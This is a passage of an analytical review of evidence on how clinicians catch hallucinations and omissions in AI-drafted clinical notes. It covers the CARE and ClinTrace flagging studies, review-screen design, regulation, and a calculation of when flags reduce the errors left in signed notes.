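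How easily clinicians can check the system's output may also matter. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more often when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce this tendency and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 German trainees in general practice that help explain why verification can be difficult. The interviews covered the use of language models for diagnosis and treatment decisions, not the review of drafts. Trainees often checked answers against guidelines and their own knowledge, and one said that noticing a mistake takes a certain amount of knowledge. These checks can catch an impossible dose, but not an invented normal chest examination,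 which contradicts nothing in a textbook. To catch that error, the clinician has to remember the visit or look at the transcript.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial that tested whether the chatbot changed what physicians wrote in their notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of assisted and unassisted physicians, and the researchers concluded that physicians were not adopting the chatbot's content directly. This is good evidence against widespread copying, but a few copied errors would probably not have made the notes distinguishable either.

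### CARE's clinician study

Bedi and colleagues are among the few to have tested sentence-level flags with clinicians. Three clinicians, all co-authors on the CARE paper, each reviewed 25 documents from ACI-Bench and MIMIC-BHC. The team randomly assigned each document to appear with or without CARE's flags, giving 37 reviews with flags and 38 without. The clinicians read the source and the draft, highlighted important source sentences missing from the draft, and then edited it.

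| | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or surfaced by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions surfaced by CARE | – | 56.7% |
| Hallucinated sentences that the clinician removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The first row, the study's main result, counts an omission as covered once CARE displays it, even if the clinician never looks at it. Clinicians using CARE highlighted 60.3% of the omissions. The remaining 18.7 points of the 79.0% coverage are omissions that CARE displayed but the clinician did not highlight.

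The measure would have risen substantially even if the flags had no effect on anyone. Suppose the clinicians had ignored CARE and gone on finding 50.4% of the omissions, and that CARE surfaced 56.7% independently of what they found. Together they would have covered

1 − (1 − 0.504) × (1 − 0.567) = 78.5%.

That is almost exactly the reported figure. The two sets of findings probably overlap more than this, because some omissions are obvious to everyone, so the flags may have had some effect. But the 79.0% mainly shows that CARE finds many omissions that clinicians overlook, and it doesn't show that clinicians used the information.

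The rise from 50.4% to 60.3% in the clinicians' own highlights is better evidence of an effect on their behaviour, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). One clinician's rate barely changed, from 70% to 71%, while the other two improved from 63% to 76% and from 20% to 33%. With only three readers and such different starting points, the average is weak evidence about clinicians in general.

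The final summaries show no sign of a benefit. GPT-5 relabelled 70 of the edited summaries. By GPT-5's labels, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points, with or without CARE. If the clinicians noticed more omissions with the flags on, they apparently did not add more of the missing content to the summary. No clinician scored the final versions, so GPT-5 may have missed a difference.

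The results for hallucinations are also ambiguous. Clinicians removed or rewrote more hallucinated sentences with CARE, but they changed 58% of the unflagged ones and 51% of the flagged ones. If the flags had caused the improvement, clinicians should have changed a larger share of the flagged sentences. One clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which would change many hallucinated sentences whether or not the clinician had noticed a problem.

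The study did not record whether a clinician accepted or rejected each flag. A clinician who left a flagged sentence alone may have missed the flag, or read the source and disagreed with GPT-5's label. The second possibility is realistic, given how often GPT-5 and clinicians disagreed about hallucinations in the labelling exercise.

False alarms were common. CARE surfaced an average of 25.1 source sentences per review, of which GPT-5 labeled 17.7% as omissions. The clinicians' own highlights were no more precise. They made nearly 34 per review, of which 15.2% were omissions. This suggests that clinicians reviewing a draft consider much more to be missing than the reference labels include, and every percentage of "omissions found" in the study depends on those labels.

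The time result is mildly encouraging because reading the flags did not noticeably lengthen the review, although a difference of a minute or two could have gone undetected. But the clinicians read the whole source in both conditions, at about eight seconds per source sentence, whereas a doctor signing a visit note rarely rereads the transcript. Flags might help that doctor more than they helped the study's reviewers, because the doctor is likely to miss more without them, but the doctor might also read the flags less carefully.

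In six survey responses, clinicians gave moderately positive ratings for helpfulness on a five-point scale: 3.7 for the hallucination flags and 3.5 for the omission highlights. The flags came from an earlier version of CARE with different judge scores, so the study doesn't test the thresholds in the final paper.

Yan and colleagues did not test ClinTrace with clinicians, so it is unknown whether a coloured background or warning icon would lead them to correct the sentences it flags.

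### Good drafts that save no time

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in China in which three physicians reviewed 24 reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. Qwen3-8B drafted the text, and the screen showed charts of the patient's readings beside the sentences they supported.

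The physicians rated each draft from 1 to 10, with 5 representing their usual manual work. The average was 4.86, and they changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. One case had a minor safety concern, and none had a critical one. Yet the average rating for time saved was 4.79, slightly below the manual baseline, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues call this an accountability paradox. The physician remains responsible for the report and so has to verify all of it, however accurate the draft is. This explanation is plausible, but the pilot did not test it. In a questionnaire, the physicians estimated how much time they saved, but nobody timed them. The average score for every question was also between 4.4 and 5.3, so they may have been reluctant to choose scores far from the midpoint.

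If the explanation is right, flags may help clinicians who feel obliged to check the whole draft catch more errors, but won't help them finish sooner. Flags can save time only if clinicians spend less time on the unflagged text, where the remaining hallucinations are. A supplier that promises both faster and safer review should therefore have to show what proportion of unflagged errors clinicians catch.

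### What the review screen should show

None of these studies tested interface features one at a time on flagged drafts, but clinicians' comments and mistakes suggest several requirements.

The most basic thing clinicians need is a link from each flag to the relevant passage in the source. People defer to AI more when checking is hard, and a clinician who has to search a 15-minute transcript for one remark often won't bother. In CARE's heart failure note, one flagged line says that carvedilol is for blood pressure control. In the transcript, the doctor prescribes it right after explaining that the patient's heart failure has flared up, and doesn't mention blood pressure in that passage. If the flag linked to that passage, the clinician could settle the question in seconds.

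A clinician also needs to know which part of the sentence is in doubt. For the carvedilol line, the reason "Purpose not stated in the conversation" would direct the clinician to the purpose rather than the dose. Because explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, the reason should be short and specific, with the source text beside it so that the clinician can disagree.

The screen should also say which sources the system checked. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, asked hospital staff to rate summaries produced by the company's cancer-care app. Some of the lowest ratings went to summaries that did not make clear what period the data covered. Others went to summaries with apparent dosing errors, which occurred because the model lacked medication information the rater expected. Similarly, the label "unsupported" could mean that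 a drug appears nowhere in the patient's history, or only that the checker did not have the medication list.

Clinicians will not keep reading flags that are usually wrong. On ACI-Bench, only about 28% of CARE's hallucination flags are correct, as calculated earlier, and that share falls as drafts improve. Raising the threshold during calibration to catch the last few errors lowers the share further. A hospital could compromise by showing the most serious flags immediately and putting the rest in a list that the clinician can open, but it would then have to count any error in an unopened list as a miss.

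A support score alone does not rank withheld statements by severity. The errors that physicians reported to Taylor and colleagues ranged from an irrelevant remark about a patient's computer skills to a false instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. Both could have the same support score. Showing doses, allergies and diagnoses first would be crude, but better than following the order of the note.

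Clinicians should be able to resolve a flag in one step. In the Irvine interviews, clinicians complained about copying and pasting text between the scribe and the record, and some wanted to tell the scribe how to rewrite a passage. A flag could offer buttons to keep the sentence, replace it with wording from the source, or delete it. Each choice would also record the clinician's response, which CARE's study did not do. Clinicians might start choosing "keep" by reflex, so the log should make it obvious when someone keeps 20 flagged sentences in ten seconds.

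When a system hides a statement, it should leave a visible mark in its place, such as "One statement about allergies withheld: check the transcript", so that the clinician knows where to look. Without one, an empty allergy section could mean that the patient has no allergies, that nobody asked, or that the system was unsure. The sentences the system keeps also need careful presentation. Readers would take a green tick to mean that a sentence is correct, when the system has found only that its score is above a threshold.

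The order in which clinicians see the draft and its flags may also matter. Many of the German trainees formed their own view before consulting a language model. A review screen could let clinicians do the same by showing the draft without flags first, then adding the flags after a first reading. This would probably help clinicians stay attentive to the unflagged text, but it would take longer and needs testing.

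### What official guidance requires

Official rules, including the NHS England and MHRA guidance described earlier, make clinicians responsible for review. In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. A scribe that only drafts notes may fall outside both laws. Independent review of the basis is still a sensible standard for flags, and a warning without a link to the source would not meet it.

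Requiring review does not make it effective. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation looked at each draft and decided what to send, as a simple human-approval rule would require, yet most of the errors still got through. Hospitals therefore need to measure the quality of review as well as require it. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of notes that physicians edit heavily or not at all, as an early sign of changes in vigilance. This is easy because the scribe's supplier already has the data, but a fall in editing could also mean that the drafts have improved.

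### Adding up the whole system

The following calculation illustrates how flags and review interact. It uses ClinTrace's results for HuatuoGPT and assumed detection rates for clinicians.

In those drafts, 38.3% of sentences are unsupported, or 383 in every 1,000. When the system flags the lowest-scoring fifth of sentences, it flags 164 of those 383 and leaves 219 unflagged. If clinicians catch half of the unsupported sentences without any flags, about 192 remain in the signed text. If they catch 90% of the flagged ones when flags are shown, about 16 of those remain, and the total depends on how many of the 219 unflagged ones they still catch.

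| Share of unflagged errors caught | Left among flagged sentences | Left among unflagged sentences | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| 35% | 1.6 | 14.2 | 15.9 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 19.7 | 21.4 |

All figures after the first column are percentages of the draft's sentences. If clinicians read the unflagged text as carefully as before, flags remove a third of the errors that would otherwise remain in the signed text. If the share of errors they catch in the unflagged text falls from 50% to about 20%, the benefit disappears, and if it falls further, the signed text contains more errors than it would have without flags.

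The general formula is short. Let q be the share of unsupported statements that the system flags, f the share of those that clinicians catch, and d the share of all unsupported statements that they would catch without flags. Flags help as long as clinicians catch more than

(d − qf) / (1 − q)

of the unflagged errors. Here q is 0.43, d is 0.5 and f is 0.9, which gives about 0.20.

The answer is sensitive to the assumption that clinicians catch 90% of flagged errors. In CARE's study, they changed only 51% of flagged hallucinations. If they catch only 51% of flagged errors, the break-even point rises to 49%, so almost any loss of attention to the unflagged text would cancel the benefit.

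The break-even point also depends on how well clinicians review without flags. If they catch only a third of errors, as in the simulation with planted errors, the break-even point is below zero, so flags would help even if clinicians stopped checking unflagged text, provided they still caught 90% of the flagged errors. Flagging is least suitable for careful reviewers who might check less thoroughly because of it.

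A scorer that catches more of the hallucinations is much safer in this respect. CARE's ACI-Bench drafts contain about 44 hallucinations per 1,000 sentences, and CARE flags 38 or 39 of them. Clinicians who caught half of the 44 without flags would leave 22. Clinicians who had flags but missed every unflagged hallucination would leave about nine if they caught 90% of the flagged ones. If they caught 51%, they would leave about 24, slightly more than without flags. For CARE, how clinicians respond to a flag therefore matters more than how closely they read the unflagged sentences.

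The sum leaves out the correct statements that clinicians might delete. ClinTrace's cutoff flags about 36 supported sentences per 1,000, while CARE flags about 98 on ACI-Bench. The sum also weights all errors equally, so a system could have a better total even if clinicians missed more of the dangerous errors.

There is little direct evidence so far on whether flags make clinicians pay less attention to unflagged text. In CARE's study, clinicians changed 58% of the unflagged hallucinations, compared with 47% of all hallucinations in the reviews without flags, so there was no sign of a decline. But the three reviewers were also authors of the CARE paper, and they may have read more carefully than clinicians would in daily practice. The mammogram experiment shows that a large decline is possible when readers have come to trust a system.

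Before using flags on real patients, a hospital could test whether they make clinicians miss more unflagged errors. It could give clinicians practice notes with known errors that the system leaves unflagged, and compare how many they catch with the flags on and off. About 40 such errors in each condition would usually be enough to detect a fall in the share caught from 50% to 20%. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take nearly 400 in each.
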